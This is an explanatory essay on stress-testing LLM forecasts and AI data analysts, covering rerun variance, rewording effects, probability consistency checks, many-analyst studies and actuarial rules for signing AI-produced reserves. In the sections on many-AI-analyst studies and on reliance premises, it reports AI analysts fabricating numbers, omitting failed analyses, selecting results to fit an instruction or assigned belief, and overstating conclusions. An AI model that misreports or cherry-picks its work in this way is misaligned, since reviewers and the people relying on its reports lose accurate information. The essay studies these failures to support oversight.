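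Testers can still change what goes into the system and how it runs. In Xu and colleagues' framework, a forecasting system has a question, a body of information, tools, a memory and a final step that turns its work into a forecast. A tester could vary any of these, for example by limiting the number of searches or, as in the experiments on explanations, removing evidence. Testers can also reword the question, reorder its parts, repeat it or ask logically related questions, which takes few resources and no access to the LLM's activations.

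### Asking the same question again

A tester first needs to repeat the same forecast unchanged, to see how much the answers vary by chance before attributing a change to anything else. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a complete forecasting system based on GPT-5.4 five times on each question. The standard deviation of the five probabilities for a question averaged 4.1 percentage points.

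A standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs is fairly stable, but it limits what a single comparison can show. If a tester runs the original question once and a reworded version once, the difference between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 4.1 × √2, or 5.8 points, so a shift of less than about 11 points could easily be chance. With ten runs of each version, the threshold falls to about 3.6 points.

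*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) also found high stability. Researchers asked an LLM for three forecasts in each of 6,075 cases from a survey of companies, and about 96 percent of the variance was between cases rather than between repeated answers. Part of this stability may reflect how much the cases differed, and an LLM that makes the same false assumption every time will also give stable answers.

Some outputs are choices instead of numbers, such as which reserving method to use. For these, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, suggest running the same prompt many times, recording how often each answer appears, then changing the prompt and repeating the process. One way to compare the two sets of answers is the total variation distance:

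D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i before and after the change. Suppose an AI analyst picks the chain ladder in 70 percent of runs and Bornhuetter-Ferguson in 30 percent, and a reworded request makes it 50 percent each. Then D = ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the rewording changed the balance by 20 percentage points. A reviewer who had seen only one report would not have known that the choice of method depended on the wording or varied between runs at all.

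### Rewording and reordering

A sound forecast should not depend on how someone phrases the question. How well LLMs meet this standard depends on the task and the kind of change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded the instructions for an LLM that was classifying text, without changing their meaning. Restructuring the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which could be chance, so a tester who tried only synonyms would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered.

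*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found a similar unevenness in probability judgments, which are closer to forecasting than text classification is. The order of the questions substantially changed the probabilities that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave. One scenario had two versions, one saying that a man was more likely to be a doctor and the other that a woman was less likely to be one. GPT-4o's median final probability was 99 percent with both, but the version affected how negatively it rated a person in the scenario. The effect size was 0.46, compared with 0.07 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no effect for human participants. Both models are old by current standards, but the result is still a reason to test more than the headline number, because an AI analyst's report also contains evaluations that people act on.

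The order of the answer options usually has less effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put each question to several LLMs 33 times, reversing the options in 12 of the runs. All 33 answers were the same in 82.7 percent of question-LLM pairs. The main exception was GPT-5 mini on follow-up questions. Order shifted its answers by 23.3 percentage points toward the last option when it had to reply yes or no, but by 15.8 points toward the first option when it restated its view freely, so correcting for the shift in one format would have increased it in the other.

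LLMs that evaluate people's forecasts also need sensitivity testing. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), an LLM scored forecasters' written reasoning against 60 patterns. Shuffling the patterns or making small changes to the output format left 89.5 to 94.5 percent of the scores identical.

### Checking whether probabilities fit together

A tester can also ask several related questions and check the answers against the rules of probability:

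- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1.
- If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities must sum to 1.
- If one event cannot happen without another, it cannot be more likely than the other.

Forecasts of unpaid claims can be checked against each other without waiting years to see what the claims cost. For instance, the claims cannot be more likely to exceed 28 million than 25 million. If two answers conflict in this way, at least one must be wrong.

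Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied all three checks to GPT-5.1 with web search. They took 1,587 questions from a forecasting benchmark, used another LLM to write related questions, and had GPT-5.1 answer each one separately. For an event and its opposite, the average squared difference between the summed probabilities and 1 was 0.047, a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes, it was 0.224, or about 47 points. Squaring gives large misses more weight in these averages, and errors have more chances to add up in a larger set. Violations of the third rule averaged less than 2 points.

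Independent variation between runs explains only part of this. Averaging ten runs per question reduced combined violations of the first two rules by 42 percent, but if such variation were the only cause, the reduction should have been at least about two thirds. GPT-5.1 therefore seems to have used different assumptions for some related questions, perhaps because each wording led it to different evidence. The model is more than a year old, and newer LLMs may be more consistent.

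Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them accurate. Suppose an LLM gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The nearest consistent forecast is 45 percent for both. If the true probabilities are 40 and 30 percent, the adjustment improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was correct. One of the methods Yuan and colleagues tested had an LLM revise the forecasts without special training. It removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4 percent worse.

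Their own method worked better. They trained a smaller LLM to read the forecasts and written reasoning for a group of related questions, then revise the forecasts together. The violations fell by 82 to 90 percent and the Brier score improved by 9.3 percent. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7 percent, so the reasoning evidently contained useful information.

Passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after researchers trained a small LLM to forecast, its inconsistency across rewordings fell from 0.030 to 0.020, where zero is perfect, but its inconsistency between events and their opposites rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

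### What the tester did not think to change

All these tests cover only what the tester thought to vary. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work in risk modeling at a bank and an insurer, acknowledge that nobody can anticipate every relevant change to a prompt before a system goes into use. A reviewer can at least go through a spreadsheet's inputs one by one, but has to suspect an assumption in an LLM's output before designing a test for it.

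Suppose an LLM forecasts unpaid claims on the assumption that medical costs will keep rising at their recent pace. Its forecasts could stay the same under every rewording of the question and obey every rule of probability, because they all share that assumption. A tester who suspected this could add a report of a sharp rise in hospital prices to the prompt and see whether the forecasts changed. But the tester would have to think of medical costs first, since the forecasts' stability and consistency would not reveal the assumption.

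A sensitivity test can mislead if it varies the right assumption over too narrow a range. An actuary pricing long-term care insurance in the 1980s, assuming that 5 percent of policies would lapse each year, might have tested 4 and 6 percent. Ignoring deaths, those rates would leave between 29 and 44 percent of the policies in force after 20 years. At 1 percent, which turned out to be closer to the actual rate, 82 percent would remain. The test would have shown that lapses were important but still given false reassurance about the premiums. A second actuary with different experience might have tried 1 percent, which is one reason to give the same data to more than one analyst.

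## How far AI analysts differ when given the same data

In a many-analyst study, several people or teams independently analyze the same data to answer the same question. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (2021) justifies such studies on the grounds that theory rarely dictates how to analyze a dataset. A result therefore usually depends on choices by one researcher or a small group, and equally justifiable choices might have led to a different result. The organizers don't have to suspect a particular assumption in advance, as they would to run a sensitivity test.

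In a multiverse analysis, an investigator lists the defensible options for each of the same choices and computes the result of every combination. The six reserves worked out earlier, from 23.0 to 29.5 million, are a very small multiverse. Ten choices with three options each would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. The method covers only the listed options, while a many-analyst study shows what competent people actually do. Del Giudice and Gangestad have warned that too many arbitrary options can turn a multiverse into a "black hole" for analysis.

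### Human teams

In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

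In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. No two teams made the same major decisions or arrived at the same numbers. The organizers tried to catalog every decision, but the decisions they recorded explained less than 2.6 percent of the variance in the results. They also found that the teams' beliefs explained little. However, when Borjas and Breznau later reanalyzed the data, they found that anti-immigration researchers tended to report more negative effects than pro-immigration researchers.

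*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) provides the broadest evidence. At least five people reanalyzed one claim from each of 100 published studies, and only 34 percent of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. Disagreement among AI analysts therefore doesn't necessarily make them worse than human analysts.

### Nearly 5,000 AI analyses

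Studies with dozens of human teams take months or years to organize. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the teams with AI analysts and collected 4,946 complete analyses. They used four LLMs from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) and three datasets:

- the soccer data from the 2018 study
- a randomized trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower
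- US election surveys, used to test whether people who watch more national TV news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely

The researchers fixed the quantity to be estimated for each question, and the AI analysts chose everything else, including which variables to use, how to treat missing data and which statistical model to fit. The prompt also assigned each AI analyst one of five attitudes.

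| Attitude | Instruction | Failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | Suspect that the hypothesis is false and try to disconfirm it | 21% |
| Neutral | Analyze the data rigorously | 23% |
| Favorable | Expect confirmation but follow sound practice | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Maximize support above all else and don't mention the exercise in the report | 57% |

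Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the AI analysts, audited the full record of each analysis, including the code and its output. It rejected analyses with invented results, the wrong target quantity or serious errors of method. The audit was necessary because some AI analysts in early trials could not open the data files but still wrote confident reports with made-up numbers. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the audits by hand and found no major disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own analyses failed least often, at 18 percent. They may have been better, but the study cannot rule out that the auditor was somewhat lenient toward a familiar style.

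The AI analysts still disagreed widely in the 3,303 analyses that passed. On the TV news question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongly confirmation-seeking attitude than with the skeptical one, by 34 percentage points on that question and 66 points on the programming question.

These differences came from ordinary technical choices. On the TV news question, skeptical AI analysts usually weighted the survey responses to match the population, while strongly confirmation-seeking analysts often did not. On the programming question, the strongly confirmation-seeking analysts removed outliers much more often. In the soccer data, the skeptical analysts often accounted for the same player appearing many times, an adjustment that makes the estimate less certain. A reviewer who read only one report would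 see a defensible choice and no sign of the instruction behind it.

The 34 to 66 point range comes from comparing extreme instructions, and few honest users would tell an AI analyst to maximize support by any means. Estimates also vary less when the method is already documented. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human research team that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The estimates clustered around the team's own, and the remaining variation came from choices that the team's description did not cover.

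### Two figures for the audit

By the count above, 67 percent of the analyses passed the audit. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), a later paper that reuses some of the data, gives the same study's pass rate as 86 percent. The figure may have been revised in the version it cites, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, but a mix-up with another study is more likely. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that 137 of its own 160 AI analyses (86 percent) passed an AI review, and *ForkSCOPE* discusses the two studies side by side.

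Neither figure is a general pass rate for AI analysts. Bertran and colleagues included weaker LLMs and instructions that invited bad practice. Under the three milder sets of instructions, 77 to 79 percent of all analyses passed, as did 92 to 97 percent of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Miao and colleagues told every AI analyst to be rigorous and had other AI agents criticize each report so it could be revised before the final review.

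Human reviewers were stricter than the AI reviewer. Miao and colleagues had three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judge each of 40 analyses from a written summary. A majority found no major error in 31 of them (78 percent), but the reviewers often disagreed. Deciding whether an analysis is defensible takes judgment, so the spread of results left after review depends on who does the reviewing.

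### Stable estimates and changeable verdicts

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) measured the estimates that AI analysts produced separately from the conclusions they drew from them. It reported 20 runs each of Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) on the immigration question that Breznau and colleagues had given to human teams.

The AI analysts' estimates were broadly similar to those of the human teams. The share that could not be distinguished from zero was 77 percent for Claude Code, 61 percent for Codex and 59 percent for a sample of 20 human teams. The researchers then repeated the runs with two other prompts. One told the AI analyst that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The other told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

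| Prompt | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With the instruction to select, Claude Code's verdicts reversed, although its estimates hardly changed. The share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 19 to 26 percent, which could be due to chance. The rule for turning estimates into a verdict did change. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code often set a rule in advance, such as declaring support only if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Ten of its 20 conclusions quoted such a rule, compared with only two after the instruction to select.

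Claude Code was partly following its instructions, so the result is weak evidence of a hidden bias in the LLM. The result matters more for readers who receive the report without the prompt. An actuary reviewing an AI analyst's reserve could find every calculation sound and still be misled by a sentence calling the reserve "adequate," unless someone had defined that term in advance.

### Assigned beliefs

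Miao and colleagues found that an assigned belief alone could shift the estimates AI analysts reported. They gave the analysts opposing beliefs on four questions: immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each analyst fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On all four questions, the reported results leaned toward the assigned belief.

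For immigration, the gap between AI analysts on the two sides was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human researchers with opposing views. The researchers also shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The AI analysts still produced a gap of 0.008, which can only have come from how they searched and what they chose to report.

The researchers recorded every model the AI analysts ran, so they could see how the gap between the two sides formed. The two sides got almost the same results in the first round, but then tried different approaches. AI analysts with a pro-immigration belief more often measured immigration by yearly arrivals, which tended to give positive effects, and less often by the number of immigrants already in the country, which tended to give negative ones. Each side also tended to report a result that fit its belief better than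 its average model did.

Alizadeh and colleagues used the same survey data and found no detectable effect of a stated belief. The results probably differ in part because the teams measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, while Miao and colleagues compared only the one that each AI analyst picked, so only the second measure would reflect selection at the last step. Selection cannot explain everything, since the models that the AI analysts tried had already diverged before that step. The ten rounds of searching may also have given a belief more opportunity to influence the analysis.

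### The same numbers under another name

An AI model's beliefs may shape its analysis even when the user assigns it none. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) first measured which propositions four LLMs treated as more likely. All four rated alcohol as a more likely cause of throat cancer than COVID-19 vaccination. Yang then gave them synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure caused the cancer. The numbers were identical each time, but the exposure was labeled alcohol, vaccination or "X." Similar tests covered election fraud and the outcome of a military attack, bringing the total to 1,800 runs.

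In the main medical test, the exposure was harmful. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently found the harm when the exposure was labeled alcohol, but not when it was labeled vaccination. One cause was adjusting for follow-up visits and medication, which came after the exposure. Such adjustments can remove part of the effect being measured. Opus 4.8 preferred a statistical model with this adjustment in 66 percent of the vaccine runs and 6 percent of the alcohol runs.

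An analyst who knows the research on vaccines has good reason to doubt a surprising result, and might think that different exposures need different adjustments. Yang tested whether this explained the models' choices by using data in which the exposure was harmless but the same adjustment made it look harmful. GLM-5.2, which had earlier used the adjustment more for vaccines, now preferred it in 20 percent of alcohol runs and no vaccine runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash's preference also reversed, but Opus 4.8 never preferred the adjustment in these data. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive," which seems right.

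Even a reasonable prior causes problems if the user doesn't know about it. An insurer might ask an AI analyst to analyze only the insurer's own claims, then combine the result with industry experience. If the analyst had already used industry experience, the insurer would count it twice.

Clearer instructions reduced the effect in GLM-5.2, the LLM for which Yang reports this test. With the original prompt, it found harm in 100 percent of alcohol runs and 12 percent of vaccine runs, a gap of 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified the total causal effect as the target, and to 54 when it also included the fact that the visits and medication came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost the same verdicts under every name in the medical and military tests, though not in the election test, so better LLMs may reduce the problem further.

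### Reporting the whole spread

Bertran and colleagues propose treating a result as a distribution across plausible analyses instead of a single number. This has become affordable, as an analysis in the study by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. But someone can also cheaply run many analyses and publish only the most convenient one, so readers need to know how many were run.

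Miao and colleagues offer a measure of how unusual a reported result is, which they call the m-value. Let T be the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random and t the reported result. Then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

Suppose 1,000 acceptable analyses of the reserve exist and 12 of them give 29.5 million or more. A report of 29.5 million then has an m-value of 2 × 0.012, or 0.024. Unlike an ordinary p-value, which reflects how much the data might have varied by chance under a fixed analysis, the m-value reflects variation among analyses of the same data.

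For the immigration question, the researchers kept 4,392 models that passed review. The range of the middle 95 percent of estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, which is the margin for chance that a single analysis reports. Of the results that human teams had published, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected if teams had picked analyses at random.

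A result with a low m-value can still be correct. An actuary who priced long-term care insurance in the 1980s with a 1 percent lapse rate would have been an extreme outlier, but much closer to the truth than other actuaries. The m-value also depends on which LLMs and prompts produced the comparison set.

Publishing the prompts would reveal instructions like the one that reversed Claude Code's verdicts. Publishing the code is just as important. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked both AI analysts to reproduce a published immigration study, both matched its results perfectly if they had the original code. With only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the exact figures, though they usually got the direction and significance right. The description omitted details such as how to treat the value 999,996, which the survey used for people who had not stated their income.

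### Choices that fixed lists miss

A spread in results is more useful if the reader can see which analytic choices cause it. Researchers usually sort these choices into categories they drew up themselves. Bertran and colleagues used 21 categories for the soccer analyses, but a third of the 1,120 items they extracted fit none of them.

ForkSCOPE, a system by Balaji and colleagues, uses LLMs to extract each decision from the analysis code. The LLMs then group decisions that do the same thing, and treat options as alternatives if an analyst could not sensibly use both in the same analysis. People settle the doubtful cases. The system found 317 decision points across 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones.

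Most of those points came up in only a few analyses. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers counted the effective number of options:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of analyses that took option i. If 70 percent of AI analysts use the chain ladder and 30 percent use Bornhuetter-Ferguson, N is 1 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 1.72. If the split is 90 to 10, N is only 1.22. The researchers called a choice pivotal if at least a quarter of analyses faced it and N was above 1.5. Seventeen choices qualified. The one most closely associated with the verdict was how to calculate the margin of error, which a reader interested in referees might easily skip.

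Between 7 and 9 percent of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. That figure is uncertain, because it roughly doubled when a different LLM did the reading. The full count of 317 is also unstable, since repeated runs on the same input gave between 281 and 317, although the common choices stayed the same. The test covers one dataset. Charting it cost $804, which might be worth paying for a major reserve but not for a routine one.

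### Showing users the paths not taken

Few users would read a map of 317 choices. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of a simpler display. The researchers asked 48 people for their view on a question about data, showed them AI analyses and asked again. Some people saw a single analysis with an extreme result, and others also saw analyses based on different choices.

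People who saw only one analysis rarely thought of specific alternatives, and their views moved further toward its extreme result. Those who saw several ended with views closer to the middle of the possible results, though they found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses was little better than showing three. An actuary may therefore find three reserve estimates, with the choices that explain their differences, more useful than the full set of possible estimates, provided the three aren't picked to favor a particular conclusion.

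### When all the runs agree

Suppose 100 AI analysts estimate the same reserve and nearly all of them land close to 25 million. It is tempting to conclude that the figure is robust. That follows only if their errors are independent. Let each estimate be the truth plus an error b that all the AI analysts share and an error e of its own. The error of the average of n estimates then has the variance

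Var(b) + Var(e) / n

If the error shared by all runs has a standard deviation of 2 million and the error specific to each run has a standard deviation of 1 million, a single estimate is typically off by about 2.2 million and the average of 100 estimates by about 2.0 million. The spread between runs reflects only the run-specific errors, so someone who judged by the spread alone would put the uncertainty of the average at 0.1 million, one twentieth of the true figure.

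Shared errors of this kind do occur. In Yang's data, GLM-5.2 missed a real harm in 88 percent of the vaccine runs, so a user who repeated the analysis would have become more confident in the wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra's unguided child welfare code also never had the right target.

Adding an LLM from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the choices behind each pair of models and found that Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. For example, both rarely included Eastern Europe, while a quarter of the human teams included it. Miao and colleagues found that m-values based on Codex closely tracked those based on Claude Code. They interpreted this as a sign that the values reflect the data and not the LLM, but two LLMs with the same habits would also produce closely matching values.

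Human analysts also share errors, as actuaries did with lapse rates in long-term care insurance. So although disagreement between analysts is good evidence that a result depends on their choices, agreement is much weaker evidence that it does not.

A better test of agreement is to change something all the runs share. Yang did this by replacing "vaccination" with "X." An insurer could hide its name and the type of policy, though the AI analysts might legitimately need that information. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes altering the data to see whether an AI analyst can tell a real pattern from noise. If 100 AI analysts report the same trend in claims after someone has shuffled the years, their agreement on the original data is little evidence that the trend is real.

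## Peer review and professional responsibility

Shuffling the years in a claims dataset can show that a trend reported by 100 AI analysts is not real, but someone has to think of the test and act on the result. In insurance and banking, reviewers are responsible for much of this work. In a peer review, a qualified person who did not produce an estimate examines its data, methods, assumptions and conclusions. Effective challenge is more demanding. The Federal Reserve guidance uses the term for critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed.

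A reviewer needs skill, independence and enough standing to get errors corrected. Suppose a reserve uses a tail factor of 1.05 and should use 1.10. A trainee actuary may notice the error but lack the standing to change it. The finance director has the standing, but may also have a bonus that depends on this year's profit. An outside consultant may be skilled and independent, yet write a memo that nobody has to answer. The guidance adds that a review's quality depends on its rigor, not on where the reviewers sit in the organization.

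Actuarial rules are less strict. The Actuarial Standards Board says only that an actuary "may consider" a review by another qualified professional, depending on the model's nature and complexity.

### Reviewing a model and signing for its result

A reviewer gives an opinion on the work, but the actuary who signs it is responsible for the result. If a reviewer objects to a tail factor of 1.05, the appointed actuary can disagree and sign anyway. If a reserve later proves inadequate because of negligence, a favorable review may help the actuary's defense, but it does not transfer responsibility to the reviewer.

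When many people contribute to a decision, each can blame the others, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Requiring a personal signature is a deliberate way to prevent this. *Who Signs the Opinion?* claims that the law names "a person, not a process" in every country the paper covers. That is true of Switzerland and the United States but too strong for the European Union, whose insurance rules require an "actuarial function."

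The paper also points out that disciplinary bodies consider it worse for an auditor to sign without doing the work than to do it carelessly. It predicts that actuarial tribunals will take the same view of an actuary who signs an AI system's report without reviewing it.

### Relying on other people's work and models

No appointed actuary does all the work personally, so professional standards include rules for relying on others. The international standard, ISAP 1, allows this when it is reasonable and the actuary discloses it. The actuary remains responsible for the work unless they explicitly disclaim responsibility and the rules permit the disclaimer.

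The US rules on models grew out of hurricane and earthquake insurance. In the late 1990s, actuaries were setting premiums with models that meteorologists and engineers had built, and the Actuarial Standards Board approved a standard for this situation in 2000. Under the current standard, ASOP No. 56, an actuary who cannot fully inspect or understand someone else's model must not only disclose the reliance but also make a reasonable attempt at a basic understanding of:

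- the purpose its developers had in mind
- how it generally works
- what its results are most sensitive to
- its main strengths and limitations

An actuary can also rely on experts. When deciding how much to rely on them, the actuary may consider whether they are experts in the field, whether other experts have reviewed the model or disagree about it, and whether anyone has certified that it meets an official standard.

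It is unclear whether an AI analyst falls under the rules on experts or the rules on models. The rules on experts refer to individuals, so the rules on models seem to fit better. But under those rules the actuary should learn a model's major sensitivities, and an AI analyst may respond to the wording of a request in ways that neither its vendor nor its user has listed. The rules on models also make no provision for a model that chooses the method and drafts the conclusion.

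### Florida's inspections of hurricane models

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and bankrupted several insurers. Severe hurricanes are too rare for an insurer to price the risk from its own claims, so companies turned to catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of years of storms and estimate the damage to insured buildings. A few vendors sold these models and kept the details secret from competitors. Regulators therefore had to judge premiums based on calculations they could not see.

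In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. Its twelve members include actuaries, academic experts in fields such as meteorology and statistics, state officials and the insurance consumer advocate. A vendor that wants its model accepted goes through five steps:

1. The vendor answers a published set of standards on meteorology, statistics, building damage, actuarial methods and software, and runs the model on prescribed test cases.
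2. The commission reads the submission and lists gaps and questions.
3. A professional team visits the vendor for several days. It includes an actuary, a statistician, a meteorologist, a structural engineer and a computer scientist, who examine the code, data and calculations that the vendor will not publish.
4. The team publishes a report on which standards it could verify. If any are missing, the vendor can correct the model and ask for another visit.
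5. The vendor presents the model to the commission, with a closed session for trade secrets, and the commission votes. The model has to meet every standard.

Insurers must then use a model the commission has accepted to estimate hurricane losses when they file home insurance rates. They can average several accepted models but cannot adjust a model's results, which stops them from changing an assumption after the inspection. The commission revises its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year, and its acceptance of a model expires.

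The process comes close to effective challenge because the team has expertise in every part of the model, does not work for the vendor, and can block access to an important market. It has accepted models from several companies and a public model led by Florida International University. These models can still give very different losses for the same house, so an accepted model is defensible but not necessarily correct.

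The standards can also contain an assumption, as a dispute in 2006 shows. After two very destructive hurricane seasons, the vendor RMS introduced a forecast of hurricane activity over the next five years, based partly on the opinions of a small group of scientists. The forecast raised expected annual losses by an average of about 40 percent across Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast. Florida's standards required storm frequency to be based on the long historical record, so insurers could not use the new forecast to calculate hurricane losses in their home insurance rates. That rule kept a contestable judgment out of the rates, but it assumed that the past century is a fair guide to next year. No hurricane made landfall in Florida during the five years, though a quiet period can also happen by chance.

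The inspections have other limits. They do not cover the insurer's own data, so an accepted model can still give a poor estimate if the insurer has recorded wooden houses as brick. For other purposes, such as deciding how much reinsurance to buy, insurers can use models and settings that the commission has not accepted. The public cannot repeat the inspection, so it has to trust the team.

An AI analyst would be harder to inspect in this way than a hurricane model. A fixed version of a hurricane model treats the same house the same way every time, and an engineer can find the part that converts wind speed into damage. An AI analyst may use a different reserving method when the user rewords the request or the vendor updates the LLM. Inspectors could run it on prescribed test cases, but they could not learn how it selects tail factors by reading its weights.

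### Three premises of reliance

According to *Who Signs the Opinion?*, the rules on reliance assume three things about whoever did the work: that they can explain their judgments in a way that reflects what they actually did, that their mistakes follow patterns reviewers have learned to spot, and that they have the same professional duties as the person who signs. The paper argues that all three assumptions fail, at least in part, when an AI analyst does the work.

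A junior actuary can usually remember why they chose a tail factor, but tests of faithfulness have shown that the reason an AI analyst gives for its choice may not be the real one. Questioning the AI still has some value, since newer LLMs usually describe their code accurately. A reviewer can also remove one document and have the AI repeat the whole analysis with no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with a human colleague.

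The evidence is more mixed on whether AI errors look familiar. The paper describes three failures its author knows from developing such tools. A tool's report may describe results that nobody calculated, omit a failed analysis, or call a reserve adequate in stronger terms than the numbers support. The paper calls fabrication and silent omission new kinds of error, but human analysts commit them too. Other AI errors already appear in textbooks. In Yang's experiments, AI analysts adjusted for medical visits that came after the exposure, a classic mistake in studies of cause and effect. In one run that Alizadeh and colleagues examined, Claude Code stretched its threshold to count a result with a p-value of 0.10 as support.

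Actuaries may be less familiar with flawed analysis that shows no warning signs. A person who misunderstands reserving usually writes about it badly, so actuaries learn to treat a clear, well-organized report as a sign of competence. But an LLM writes fluently whether or not the analysis is sound.

The premise of shared duties is the weakest. An AI analyst cannot lose a license, and its conduct depends on its training and instructions. If an employer asked an actuary for whatever analysis best supported a low reserve, the actuary would have a professional duty not to produce a misleading report. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave a comparable instruction, Claude Code usually supported the requested hypothesis, but Codex usually did not. Claude Code also wrote less explicit plans, so a reviewer had fewer commitments to check the conclusion against.

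### Conditions for signing an AI analyst's work

*Who Signs the Opinion?* is a preprint from July 2026 that tries to replace these premises. It argues that an actuary can meaningfully sign a report by an AI analyst only under three conditions:

1. **Reproducible numbers.** Someone else can regenerate every figure exactly from the data without using the LLM. Ordinary, fixed code therefore has to do all the calculations, although the LLM may propose inputs such as the tail factor.
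2. **Traceable judgments.** The actuary can find where each important choice entered the work, whether in the prompt, a setting, the data or a logged decision by the AI analyst.
3. **Time and means to contest.** The actuary has the time, tools and expertise to replace any choice and see the change carried through to the final report before signing it.

Scientists who use AI have similar concerns. In *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), the research institute Ai2 concludes from 17 interviews that someone who hands over an analysis needs to know which methods the system used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced.

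The preprint also defines five levels of delegation. The examples here apply them to the reserve.

| Level | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out calculations that the actuary has fully specified | Multiplies 40 million by 1.575 |
| 1 | Drafts text or code under continuous direction | Writes up the actuary's choice of tail factor |
| 2 | Runs the analysis but stops at each judgment | Asks the actuary to choose between 1.05 and 1.10 |
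| 3 | Completes the analysis, including judgments, for review | Chooses 1.10 and submits a finished report |
| 4 | Sends results onward without a review of each one | Puts the reserve straight into the accounts |

The preprint argues that current law appears to rule out Level 4 for important opinions, because an actuary cannot truthfully sign work that nobody reviewed. Level 3 is acceptable if all three conditions hold. A system can also shift from one level to another in use. If a Level 2 system asks the actuary to approve 60 choices in an hour, each with a recommended answer, the actuary has one minute for each and may accept the recommendations without considering them. The system would then be making the judgments, although it would still be listed as Level 2 in the insurer's documents.

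Each condition has a test. An assessor regenerates the figures without the LLM, traces every important judgment to the log, and changes some choices to see whether the report updates correctly. To check that people are really reviewing the work, the insurer records how long they spend on it and occasionally plants errors for them to find.

The conditions are not equally effective. Reproducibility would catch an invented figure but not a poor assumption, since the reserve of 27.6 million can be reproduced exactly whether or not 1.10 was a sensible tail factor. A log can show that the AI analyst chose 1.10 after reading last year's report, but it may not show that the report was the reason. It also contains only what the system records as a choice, so an unnoticed default can remain hidden. Oversight therefore relies mostly on the third condition, which depends on how well people review.

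Building and running such tools probably helped the author identify the failures, but the preprint reports no experiment, and nobody has yet shown that systems meeting the conditions produce better reserves. Its argument that reviewers become careless relies on research in other fields.

### Automation complacency

People tend to check an automated system less carefully after it has worked well for a long time, which is called automation complacency. The underlying problem, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that automation leaves people to monitor a process that rarely goes wrong, a task they do badly. In later experiments, people overlooked problems that the system did not flag and followed its advice even when other evidence showed it was wrong.

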